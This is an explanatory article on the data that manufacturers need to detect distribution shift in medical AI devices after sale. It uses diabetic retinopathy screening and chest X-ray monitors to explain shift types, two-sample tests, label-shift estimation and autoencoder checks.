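# Data requirements for detecting distribution shift in medical AI devices after they reach the market

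## Monitoring a medical AI device after it is sold: the terms and the four kinds of data

Distribution shift in a medical AI device is a difference between the cases the manufacturer used to train and test the device and the cases it processes in clinics. The device's reported accuracy was measured on the test cases and may not hold for the clinical ones. Monitoring means detecting when it no longer holds. Tools that screen for diabetic retinopathy were among the first AI devices on the medical market, and this section uses one of them to introduce most of the terms. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. It is a common cause of blindness, which early screening can prevent.

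### One device from training to use

A technician photographs the back of the patient's eye, and the software grades the photograph on a five-step scale (no disease, mild, moderate, severe, proliferative). Disease graded moderate or worse is "referable", meaning the patient should see a specialist.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained such a tool at Google on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India that ophthalmologists had already graded. During training, the computer compared the network's answer for each photograph with the ophthalmologists' answer, adjusted the network's 22 million parameters slightly to reduce the error, and went through the whole set many times. The team then validated the tool on 9,963 photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals, none of which had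 been used in training. At the setting meant for screening, its sensitivity (the share of referable cases it caught) was 97.5% in the American set and 96.1% in the French set. Its specificity (the share of the remaining photographs it correctly cleared) was 93.4% and 93.9%, respectively.

The tool, named ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Clinics like these differ from validation sites in many small ways. Ophthalmologists had judged 99.8% of the French validation photographs fully gradable, whereas the software could not grade 20.9% of a sample from Tamil Nadu. It failed to grade 32.5% of the photographs of patients over 60, against 14.9% for younger patients, so it is less useful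 in a clinic with many older patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, also found that social and environmental conditions affected how well a retinopathy system performed.

Distribution shift can occur without any change in the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a locked model in its glossary of digital health terms as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. A clinic using a locked model can still see different patients or buy a different camera.

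In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), the source distribution, P, is the population from which the training and validation cases were drawn, and the target distribution, Q, is the population the device encounters in use. Each case can have two labels. The task label is the correct answer for the device's task, here the true disease grade, and the domain label records whether the case came from P or Q. Domain labels require no extra annotation, because the folder a photograph came from already shows which distribution it belongs to.

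Monitoring Q is part of postmarket surveillance, the legal duty to collect information about a device in use and to act on it. In the European Union, this duty falls on the manufacturer, not on the clinic or an outside auditor, so monitoring depends in practice on what data the manufacturer can get.

### The four kinds of data

A monitoring method can draw on inputs and task labels, from before and after the sale:

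| Kind of data | In the retinopathy example | When the manufacturer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs | The training and validation photographs | Before the sale |
| Source task labels | The ophthalmologists' grades for those photographs | Before the sale |
| Target inputs | Photographs from the clinics that use the tool | After the sale, if the clinics pass them on |
| Target task labels | Correct grades for the clinics' photographs | After the sale, if somebody grades them |

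Source task labels are expensive, but the manufacturer needs them to build the device and pays for them once, before the first sale. Google's 54 graders for the training photographs each graded 9,774 images on average, for a total of roughly 528,000 gradings, and validation took about 92,000 more.

Target inputs already exist, because the device cannot work without them. To obtain them, the manufacturer needs technical access to the clinic's photographs and has to satisfy data protection rules.

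Target task labels cost the most in a monitoring programme. A clinic buys a screening tool so that an ophthalmologist doesn't have to grade every photograph, so anyone checking the tool's accuracy has to have photographs graded specially. For ARDA, the monitoring team drew about 400 photographs at random each quarter from all users of the algorithm and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. Brant and colleagues describe this process, which takes some 1,200 expert gradings a quarter, as costly. Photographs can be graded at any time, but when a device predicts an event, such as a return to hospital within 90 days, the label does not exist until the 90 days are over. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes post-deployment labels as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

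Methods of detecting shift differ mainly in which of these four kinds of data they need. A method that needs no target task labels is attractive, but whether it can detect a shift depends on what has changed.

### What can change between P and Q

Let X be the input (the photograph) and Y the task label (the true grade). P(X) describes how often each kind of photograph appears in the source distribution, and P(Y) describes how common each grade is. P(Y | X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes how likely each grade is for a given photograph. Q(X), Q(Y) and Q(Y | X) describe the same things in the target distribution. The literature distinguishes three basic shifts by which of these probabilities change between source and target and which stay the same.

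Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X).

A retinopathy tool from the Singapore Eye Research Institute was trained on photographs of dilated pupils. It was tested in India on photographs of undilated pupils, which field workers took from house to house with a handheld camera. The definition of "referable" stayed the same even though the photographs were different. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, a study of 20,489 eyes, the tool correctly classified only 63% of the eyes with referable disease.

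Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while cases with the same answer look as they did before:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y).

Google's data come close to an example of pure label shift. The team deliberately included extra abnormal photographs for training, so 28.1% of the training set had referable disease, compared with 7.8% of the American validation set. Under pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same because diseased eyes and healthy eyes each look the same as before, but the share of positive results that are correct changes. At a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%, about 85% of positive results would be correct in a population where 28.1% have the disease. Where 7.8% have it, about 56% would be correct, because more of the eyes are healthy and each healthy eye has a small chance of a false positive.

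Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers:

P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X), while P(X) = Q(X).

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of updated clinical guidelines that change the correct label for the same patient features. If a health service began referring patients with mild retinopathy to a specialist, a locked model would still label their photographs "come back next year".

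Real changes seldom fit just one definition, and Guan and colleagues note that concept drift in practice may occur together with a change in the inputs. The definitions are still useful because they show what each kind of data can reveal. A manufacturer can detect covariate shift by comparing source and target photographs, but no number of unlabelled photographs would reveal pure concept drift, because it leaves the inputs unchanged. A change in the inputs doesn't rule out concept drift either. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same, and that this is usually impossible to verify without a separate test. The separate test requires task labels.

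### Subgroup shift, and why outlier detection misses it

A manufacturer might validate its tool on a broad mix of hospitals, cameras and patients, then sell it mainly to hospitals with older cameras. The validation set included photographs from older cameras, so every new photograph resembles some that the manufacturer has already seen, but the proportions have changed. This is subgroup shift, in which P and Q differ but every case that can occur in Q could also have occurred in P. It matters because accuracy can vary widely between subgroups. In the 2024 retinal study by Koch and colleagues, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups.

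A manufacturer could in principle watch for distribution shift by tallying patients' ages and ethnicities and the cameras used, but the attribute that matters is often one that nobody has recorded or yet recognised as important.

The usual safeguard against strange inputs is outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection. It checks each case separately and flags those that look unlike the training data. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested it on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network to recognise every digit except 5, then showed it only 5s. ODIN, a widely used outlier detector that relies on the network's confidence in its answer, flagged 80% of them. They then trained a network on all ten digits and again showed it only 5s. This time ODIN flagged 4%. They had set ODIN to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images like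 those in the training data, so it detected the 5s no better than chance.

The second result is to be expected, because the network was trained on thousands of 5s and a single 5 looks normal to it. The change was in the proportion of 5s, which rose from about a tenth of the images to all of them, and a proportion can only be measured across a group of images. Outlier detection is still useful in a medical device, since a single unreadable or corrupted photograph can produce a confident wrong answer. But to find a subgroup shift, a manufacturer has to compare groups of images.

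### Comparing two groups of cases

The standard tool for that comparison is the two-sample hypothesis test. Suppose the manufacturer takes 500 photographs from its reference set, the stored sample from P, and 500 from a new clinic, and calculates the average brightness of each batch. The averages will differ a little even if nothing has changed, because the batches contain different eyes. The manufacturer uses the test to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

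The test starts from a null hypothesis, written H0, that P = Q. The manufacturer shuffles all 1,000 photographs together, splits them at random into two new batches of 500, recalculates the difference in brightness, and repeats this a thousand times. Shuffling removes any real difference between the clinic and the reference set, so the thousand results show how large a difference chance alone can produce. If the observed difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the manufacturer rejects H0 and concludes that the data have shifted. This version is called a permutation test. It needs only domain labels, which record whether each photograph came from the clinic or the reference set.

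Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is how often the test raises an alarm when there is no shift. The manufacturer chooses this rate by setting the cut-off. The 95% cut-off above gives a rate of 5%, or one check in twenty, which Koch and colleagues also used in 2024. The detection rate, or statistical power, is how often the test raises an alarm when there is a shift. The manufacturer can't set this rate directly, because it depends on how big the shift is, how many cases the manufacturer has, and what the test measures. A test of average brightness cannot detect a change in patients that leaves brightness the same, so tests for medical images generally use a neural network to determine what to measure. Researchers estimate the detection rate by simulating a shift, running the test on many random samples, and counting the alarms.

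The detection rate also determines how strongly the absence of an alarm suggests that no shift has occurred. If a test detects a given shift 30% of the time, it will miss seven such shifts in ten, so failing to reject H0 is very weak evidence that P and Q are the same.

### Changed data and lost accuracy

An alarm from such a test means that the cases have probably changed. A hospital wants to know whether the device has become worse. Dolin and colleagues treat these as separate hypothesis tests. In the notation used here, the data-change test is

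H0: P = Q, against H1: P ≠ Q,

and the performance test is

H0: M(P) − M(Q) ≤ τ, against H1: M(P) − M(Q) > τ.

M is the performance measure the manufacturer has chosen, such as accuracy or sensitivity, and τ (tau) is the largest drop it will tolerate. Someone has to set τ on clinical grounds. If sensitivity was 97.5% at validation and τ is five percentage points, the test raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that sensitivity in use has fallen below 92.5%. The data-change test can run on inputs alone, but M(Q) compares the device's answers with the correct ones, so measuring it directly requires target task labels. A variant of the performance test compares M(Q) with a fixed minimum standard, so it still needs target labels but no source labels.

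A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because H1 in the data-change test covers every difference between P and Q, including improvements. A clinic's new, better camera will set off the alarm, and so will a failing one. With enough photographs, the test will also detect differences too small to matter to any patient. Sometimes the answer to the second question depends on the measure used. The network in the 2024 retinal study gave the right grade less often for patients who had other conditions, such as cataract or glaucoma, than for those who did not (84% against 87%), but it detected far more of their referable retinopathy (82% against 58%). A shift towards such patients would therefore lower the share of correct grades while raising the share of referable retinopathy detected.

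ARDA's record in Tamil Nadu is some evidence that a device can remain accurate when it is moved to new clinics. Its sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease there was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. Those figures exclude ungradable photographs and those on which the three graders did not reach agreement, so they probably overstate the device's accuracy somewhat.

If the test for a change in the data covers only inputs, finding no change does not show that the device is still accurate, because concept drift can ruin accuracy while the inputs stay the same. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a change in the data first and testing performance only if they find one. This is a sensible way to save expensive labels, but it can catch concept drift only if the first stage also includes some target task labels. Their own test for concept drift does require them.

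The performance test can also miss changes because it compares averages, and an average can hold steady while the device gets worse for one group of patients and better for another. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a test in which the manufacturer marks the device's answer in each case as right or wrong, then compares the pattern of errors across patients before and after the sale. The manufacturer needs a task label for every case it marks.

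## What each shift-detection test must be given

A retinal photograph of 512 by 512 pixels contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, far too many for a classical statistical test. The three tests that Koch and colleagues compared in 2024 therefore use a neural network to reduce each photograph to a few numbers, then compare those numbers between P and Q. Each test uses a different network, and what the manufacturer must supply depends mostly on how that network is trained. The study used 130,486 photographs collected in California and, in place of a commercial device, a retinopathy grading network that the researchers had trained themselves.

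### C2ST: a network that separates P from Q

The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) uses a classifier to tell whether a photograph came from P or Q. If P and Q are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, so if one reliably does better on new photographs, P and Q must differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) described this idea as relatively unexplored at the time.

The manufacturer takes photographs from the reference set and from the clinic and splits each group into a training part and a test part. It then uses the two training parts to train a domain classifier, a network that sorts photographs into P and Q. This training requires domain labels but no grades. Koch and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers, and trained it with the same settings as their grading network. A manufacturer that has built a grading device already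 has most of the necessary tools.

For each held-out photograph, the trained classifier produces a raw score f, called a logit. A positive logit means the photograph looks more like P, and a negative one means it looks more like Q. The test statistic is the difference between the average logits of the two test parts:

t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the m held-out photographs from P, and y₁ to yₘ are the m from Q. If the average logit is 0.8 for the reference photographs and −0.4 for the clinic's, t is 1.2. A permutation test then shuffles the logits between the two groups many times, and raises an alarm if 1.2 is larger than 95% of the values of t from the shuffled logits.

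The split into training and test parts is essential because a large network can memorise which of its training photographs came from the clinic, so it would separate them well even if P and Q were identical. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) add a practical reason in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*. Held-out data lets the manufacturer train the network once and shuffle only the finished scores, instead of retraining the network for every shuffle. However, photographs used for training can't be used in the test.

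Some versions of C2ST use the classifier's accuracy as the statistic. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested whether the share of held-out images that the domain classifier assigned correctly differed from the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy is easy to explain to a hospital, but unlike the average logit, it ignores how confident the classifier is. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the statistic noisier, because a very confident answer counts the same as a borderline one.

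A domain classifier can also help to explain an alarm, because the manufacturer can look at the images it assigned to Q most confidently. Rabanser and colleagues did this with the standard collection of handwritten digits, after their tests found a shift between its training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same population. Many of the images assigned most confidently to the test set were 6s. The 6s in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred, a difference that nobody would have thought to record for monitoring.

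Differences between hospitals' X-rays can be just as easy to detect. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a tool that checks the position of feeding tubes. The tool's developers combined a different type of classifier with a statistical test on the classifier's output probabilities. They detected sudden changes in the X-ray machine's manufacturer, the patients' ages and the hospital department, and the tool performed worse after each change.

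C2ST has this weakness because its classifier is trained without information about the disease. The classifier may rely on any difference between the two groups, including a new file format that does not affect the grades. In another of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the source images showed a hundred objects from one side and the target images showed them from the other. The tests detected the change, but the object-recognition network was as accurate as before.

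### MMDD: a learned measure of similarity

The deep kernel test, MMDD, compares photographs in pairs. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. With the kernels used here, the value is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If P = Q, a clinic photograph should resemble the reference photographs as much, on average, as the reference photographs resemble one another. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold:

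MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

E stands for the average, X and X′ are two independent photographs from P, and Y and Y′ are two from Q. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within the reference set, 0.7 within the clinic's photographs and 0.5 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If all three averages were 0.6, it would be zero. For some kernels, called characteristic kernels, MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical.

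In practice the manufacturer has m photographs from each distribution and estimates MMD² from them:

estimate = 1/(m(m − 1)) × Σ Hᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)

The difficult part is choosing k. A simple kernel compares two images pixel by pixel and applies the same scale of distance everywhere. Liu and colleagues show why this can fail, using an artificial example in which P and Q each consist of nine clusters of points. The clusters are in the same nine places and only their shapes differ, so a simple kernel needs very many points to separate P from Q. Their solution is to let a neural network learn the kernel, and Koch and colleagues use the same form:

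k(x, y) = [(1 − δ) gₐ(f(x), f(y)) + δ] g_b(x, y)

The network f turns each photograph into 128 numbers. The functions gₐ and g_b are Gaussian kernels, which fall smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. gₐ compares the 128 numbers, and g_b compares the pixels. The constant δ, between 0 and 1, keeps some of the pixel comparison, so that a difference still counts if f has not learned to represent it.

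The manufacturer trains f to maximize the estimated discrepancy between the training photographs from P and Q, again using only domain labels. It then estimates the discrepancy on the test photographs and sets the threshold by permutation, as for C2ST.

Researchers disagree about what the training should maximise. Liu and colleagues divide MMD² by a measure of how much its estimate varies from sample to sample, because this ratio approximately determines the detection rate. They report that maximising MMD² alone works worse. Koch and colleagues left out the division because they had found no benefit from it in earlier work, so their MMDD results apply only to the variant without it. They suspect that MMDD did worse than C2ST because engineers have much more experience training classifiers than training kernels.

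MMDD also takes much more computation than C2ST. C2ST needs one score per photograph, so a test with 500 photographs from each side takes 1,000 scores. For the same test, MMDD's estimate uses 500 × 499 = 249,500 combinations of i and j, each with four similarities, or almost a million values. This took too much memory at full resolution, so Koch and colleagues shrank the photographs from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96, about 1/28 as many pixels. Retinopathy grading needs high resolution, so the smaller photographs may lose detail that matters to the device. C2ST usually did better even on images of the same reduced size, so the lost detail was not the main reason for MMDD's weaker results.

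Mathematically the two tests are close relatives. If the kernel is simply the product of two logits, k(x, y) = f(x)f(y), the formula for MMD² becomes

E[f(X)]² + E[f(Y)]² − 2E[f(X)]E[f(Y)] = (E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)])²

and its square root is the size of the difference in average logits, which is what C2ST measures. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence. It helps to explain why the two tests need the same data: both first have to learn, from examples of each, what separates P from Q.

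### MUKS: the device's own scores

MUKS (multiple univariate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests) needs no new network because it compares scores the device already gives each photograph, one for each possible answer. A retinopathy tool with five grades, for example, gives every photograph five scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Rabanser and colleagues tested this approach against several other ways of reducing images to a few numbers and found it the best overall.

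The manufacturer runs the device on a sample from the reference set and a sample from the clinic. The reference photographs should be ones the device was not trained on, since a network tends to be more confident about its own training images and the difference could cause a false alarm. The manufacturer then takes one class, c, at a time. For any value z, let F_P(z) be the share of reference photographs whose score for that class is z or lower, and F_Q(z) the same share for the clinic. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

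t_c = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

Consider an invented device with two classes, retinopathy and glaucoma, which it scores separately. The manufacturer has six photographs from each source:

| Class | Scores in the reference set | Scores in the new clinic | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.026 |
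| Glaucoma | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.93 |

For retinopathy, the largest gap is at a score of 0.30. All six reference photographs score 0.30 or lower, but only one of the clinic's does, so the gap is 6/6 − 1/6, or 5/6. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there has been no shift. There are 924 ways to divide twelve different scores into two groups of six, and 24 of them give a gap of 5/6 or more, so the p-value is 24/924, or 0.026. For glaucoma, the gap is 2/6, which is not evidence of a shift because 860 of the 924 divisions give a gap at least that large.

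With a single class, a p-value of 0.026 would raise an alarm at the usual 5% level. But the manufacturer has run two tests, and if each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 10%. With five grades it could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall rate to at most 5% by dividing it by the number of classes, C. The test then raises an alarm only if some p-value is at or below 0.05/C, which is 0.025 for two classes and 0.01 for five. The invented clinic's p-value of 0.026 is just above 0.025, so there is no alarm. If the clinic's lowest retinopathy score had been 0.35 instead of 0.15, the groups would not have overlapped, and the p-value would have been 2/924, or 0.002, which is low enough to raise an alarm.

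The correction makes no assumption about how the tests are related, so it is safe but often stricter than necessary. The five scores of a retinopathy tool add up to 1, so when one rises, others must fall, and the five tests partly repeat one another. Koch and colleagues think the correction partly explains why MUKS detected shift less often than C2ST.

Because MUKS uses only the device's outputs, it ignores many harmless changes in the images, but it also misses harmful ones that leave the distribution of scores the same. Suppose a new camera leads the device to miss ten diseased eyes and flag ten healthy ones. If the two groups of photographs have swapped scores, the distribution is unchanged and MUKS cannot detect the twenty new errors. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, because many different images lead to the same output, but they guess that these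 cases are very unlikely unless somebody is trying to defeat the test. Guan and colleagues list other summaries of the outputs that a manufacturer can monitor with the same data, such as the device's average confidence or how often it gives each answer, but swapped scores would leave these unchanged too.

### The requirements side by side, and the first day at a new hospital

Koch and colleagues set out the data requirements of the three tests as follows:

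| Test | Images for training | Task labels for training | Images for the test | Task labels for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2ST | P and Q | None | P and Q | None |
| MMDD | P and Q | None | P and Q | None |
| MUKS | P | P | P and Q | None |

No test in the table needs a task label from Q, and so none of the three can detect pure concept drift.

On the day a new hospital switches the device on, the manufacturer has its source photographs and their grades but no data from Q. It can already set up MUKS, because the test uses the device itself as its network and the manufacturer can calculate the reference scores in advance. The first test can run as soon as the hospital has processed one batch of patients. In principle, the hospital needs to send only the five scores for each photograph, not the photograph itself.

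C2ST and MMDD need two sets of photographs from the hospital, one for training and one for testing, before they can run. In the 2024 study, the training set ranged from 100 photographs for the easiest shifts to 30,000 for the hardest. A busy hospital might produce 100 photographs in days, but a small clinic might never reach 30,000. The device grades patients while the photographs are being collected, so if the hospital has differed from the validation sites since the start, the device will have graded patients under that shift before either test can detect it.

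The manufacturer may also have to repeat this wait. A domain classifier trained on a hospital's first photographs has learned how those photographs differ from the reference set. If the hospital buys a new camera a year later, the classifier may not detect the differences it introduces, and the manufacturer would have to collect new photographs and train again. The manufacturer may also need a separate classifier for each hospital, because a single one trained on all of them could miss a change at one small site.

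Koch and colleagues argue that the need for target images should not be an obstacle in many settings, because C2ST and MMDD can use them without labels. That holds only if hospitals release the images. A hospital that wants to do its own monitoring has plenty of photographs from Q, but it has nothing from P to compare them with unless the manufacturer shares the reference set, or at least the reference scores for MUKS.

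### Black box shift estimation: how common has the disease become?

An alarm from MUKS doesn't identify what has changed. If a manufacturer is willing to assume pure label shift, it can use the same outputs to estimate how common each answer has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black box shift estimation. They imagine a pneumonia tool trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. In January the same tool flags 5% of patients. There is probably an outbreak, but 5% is not the true rate, because the tool misses some cases and flags some patients who don't have pneumonia.

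The correction uses the tool's error rates on labelled source data, which pure label shift leaves unchanged. If Ŷ is the tool's answer and Y the correct one, then for every possible answer i

Q(Ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P(Ŷ = i | Y = j) × Q(Y = j)

The manufacturer can measure the left side by counting the tool's answers in the clinic. It knows P(Ŷ = i | Y = j) from validation, which produces a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the tool gives each answer for each correct answer. The only unknowns are the Q(Y = j), the frequencies of the correct answers in the clinic. With k possible answers, there are k equations for k unknowns.

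For a tool that only separates referable retinopathy from the rest, the calculation is short. Google's tool, with its sensitivity of 97.5% and specificity of 93.4%, would have flagged about 13.7% of the American validation photographs, 7.8% of which showed referable disease. Suppose a clinic reports that the tool is flagging 20%. If q is the true share of referable disease there,

0.20 = 0.975q + 0.066(1 − q)

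which gives q = 0.147. Referable disease is almost twice as common in the clinic as in validation, and nobody has had to grade a single new photograph.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the shift must be pure label shift. Second, every disease that occurs in Q must also have occurred in P. This assumption failed when chest X-ray tools trained before 2020 were first used on COVID-19 patients. Third, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which means the tool's answers must differ enough between diseases for the equations to have a single solution. The manufacturer can check invertibility before the sale, and it is not guaranteed. The network in the 2024 retinal study correctly graded only 4% of photographs with severe retinopathy. If a tool grades nearly all severe cases as "moderate", its answers contain almost no information about how many severe cases there are. For such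 tools, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the full scores instead of the final answers, or merging the classes that the tool cannot separate.

Violating the label shift assumption is more dangerous because the calculation still produces a plausible number. Suppose referable disease in the clinic has stayed at 7.8%, but a poor camera has lowered the tool's specificity from 93.4% to 86.6%. The tool would again flag 20% of photographs, and the equation would again give 14.7%. The manufacturer would conclude that referable disease is more common at the clinic, when the tool is actually producing twice as many false positives among healthy patients.

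Lipton and colleagues propose a check that could expose some of these errors, but it requires the clinic's images as well as the tool's answers. The manufacturer reweights its source images to match the estimated frequency of each disease, then uses a kernel to compare them with the clinic's images. The two sets should match if only the disease frequencies have changed. They probably would not match if the clinic's photographs came from a poor camera.

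Detection is safer than estimation because it doesn't depend on the label shift assumption. A fixed tool produces the same distribution of answers on identical populations, so a real difference in the answers always means that something has changed. If all three assumptions hold, unchanged answers also mean that the disease frequencies are unchanged.

### Autoencoders: a check on one image at a time

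An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the n pixels of the original, x, and those of the rebuilt version, x̂:

error = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The manufacturer trains the autoencoder on source images and needs no labels. An autoencoder trained on retinal photographs should reconstruct another retinal photograph well and a photograph of a foot badly, so a large error suggests that an image is unlike the training images. This monitor needs the least from the hospital of all those described here. It can check the first patient's photograph and can run on the clinic's own computer. *Chester* (2019) describes a chest X-ray tool that runs on the user's machine and includes such a check. Its developers found that the check tended to flag images from one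 pneumonia collection as outliers, and they could not tell whether the images really were unusual or the check had failed.

The check can miss inputs that differ from the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild some inputs that lie far from all its training data. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) calls the successful rebuilding of outliers a leading cause of failure. The problem also affects variational autoencoders, a common type whose codes follow a probability distribution. Training does not prevent it because the network learns to rebuild normal images without ever being penalised for rebuilding outliers.

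Improving the autoencoder doesn't solve the problem. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), which reviews methods for medical images, reports that imperfect reconstruction causes many false positives, but that an autoencoder that reconstructs better also reconstructs the anomalies better. The source images must also be free of outliers. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) found that if a small fraction of the training images are outliers, further training steadily reduces the error on them. A manufacturer that left some blurred photographs in its training set would therefore make its test worse at detecting blurred photographs.

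Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) offer a partial remedy in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They also measure how far an image's code lies from the codes of the training images. The added measure often improved detection and needs no extra data but, like any check on single images, it cannot detect a subgroup shift.

An autoencoder can also serve as the first stage of a group test. The manufacturer discards the rebuilt images and compares the codes from P with those from Q. Rabanser and colleagues tried this with trained autoencoders and with untrained ones, whose connections had random strengths. When they compared the codes using MMD, the untrained version did best of all the methods they tried. A random network needs no training images, so a manufacturer could run this test with only a batch of photographs from P and another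 from Q.

### CheXstray: headers, image features and outputs together

Hospitals store X-rays in a standard file format called DICOM, with a header that records facts such as the patient's age and sex, the maker of the machine and the direction of the beam. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) built a monitor that combines these headers with the images and the device's outputs. They tested it on about 90,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, training on images from before 2013, using those from 2013 as the reference set, and monitoring those from 2014 as a stream.

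Every day, the monitor compares the most recent 30 days of X-rays with the reference set. It calculates a separate statistic for each header field, each number in the code of a variational autoencoder, and each of the device's scores. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for quantities such as age, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones, for categories such as sex. Soin and colleagues chose the autoencoder's code over its reconstruction error because a single error figure gives little information about what has changed.

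Dozens of separate statistics would be of little use to a hospital, so the monitor merges them into one number, the multi-modal concordance:

MMC = Σ αᵢ × (mᵢ − ζᵢ)/ηᵢ

Here mᵢ is one of the statistics, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its mean and standard deviation during the reference period, so the fraction shows how unusual the statistic's current value is. The signs are chosen so that MMC falls as the new X-rays become less like the reference set. The weight αᵢ is larger for statistics that rose and fell with the device's accuracy. To calculate the weights, the manufacturer needs source task labels, because it must measure accuracy on many different samples of source images, including some on which the device does badly. It needs no task labels from Q, but it does need the headers, images and scores of the X-rays it monitors.

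Soin and colleagues simulated a filing error by adding side-view X-rays to a stream meant to contain only frontal ones. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the device gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to one without it. The AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and MMC fell to about −4. When the stream contained only side views, the AUROC fell to about 0.75 and MMC to about −8. MMC also fell when they added children's X-rays that had no headers, so the monitor can work without some of its inputs.

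The close agreement between MMC and accuracy is less impressive in their main experiment because the monitor was tuned to the kind of change it was tested on. They lowered accuracy by feeding in X-rays on which the device was uncertain or wrong, and they had set the weights using X-rays selected in the same way. Without the weights, MMC barely distinguished between streams with different accuracy.

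Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested MMC+, a successor to CheXstray, on a naturally occurring change. They used all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021, a period that includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. CheXstray's autoencoder has to be trained on local images, and retraining it changes the codes, which makes all earlier comparisons invalid. MMC+ replaces the autoencoder with a fixed network that Microsoft had already trained on a wide range of medical images, so a new hospital doesn't need to supply training images for that part of the monitor.

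MMC+, which rises as the data become less similar, was steady until mid-March 2020, then rose sharply and stayed high. The device also became much worse at detecting enlarged hearts but better at detecting lung opacity, an abnormally white area of the lung. The AUROC for enlarged hearts was within its normal range in 71% of the 30-day periods when MMC+ was below its alarm threshold, and in 5% of those when it was above. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the figures were 85% and 81%, so an alarm was almost no help in telling whether the AUROC for edema was normal. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high MMC+ is a sensitive but not a specific sign of changed performance.

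The headers suggested a reason for the trouble with enlarged hearts. The share of X-rays taken with the beam passing from front to back rose from under 20% before the pandemic to over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in these images, which makes a truly enlarged heart harder to recognise. However, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some artefacts in medical images do not show up in the metadata and can be found only in the image itself.

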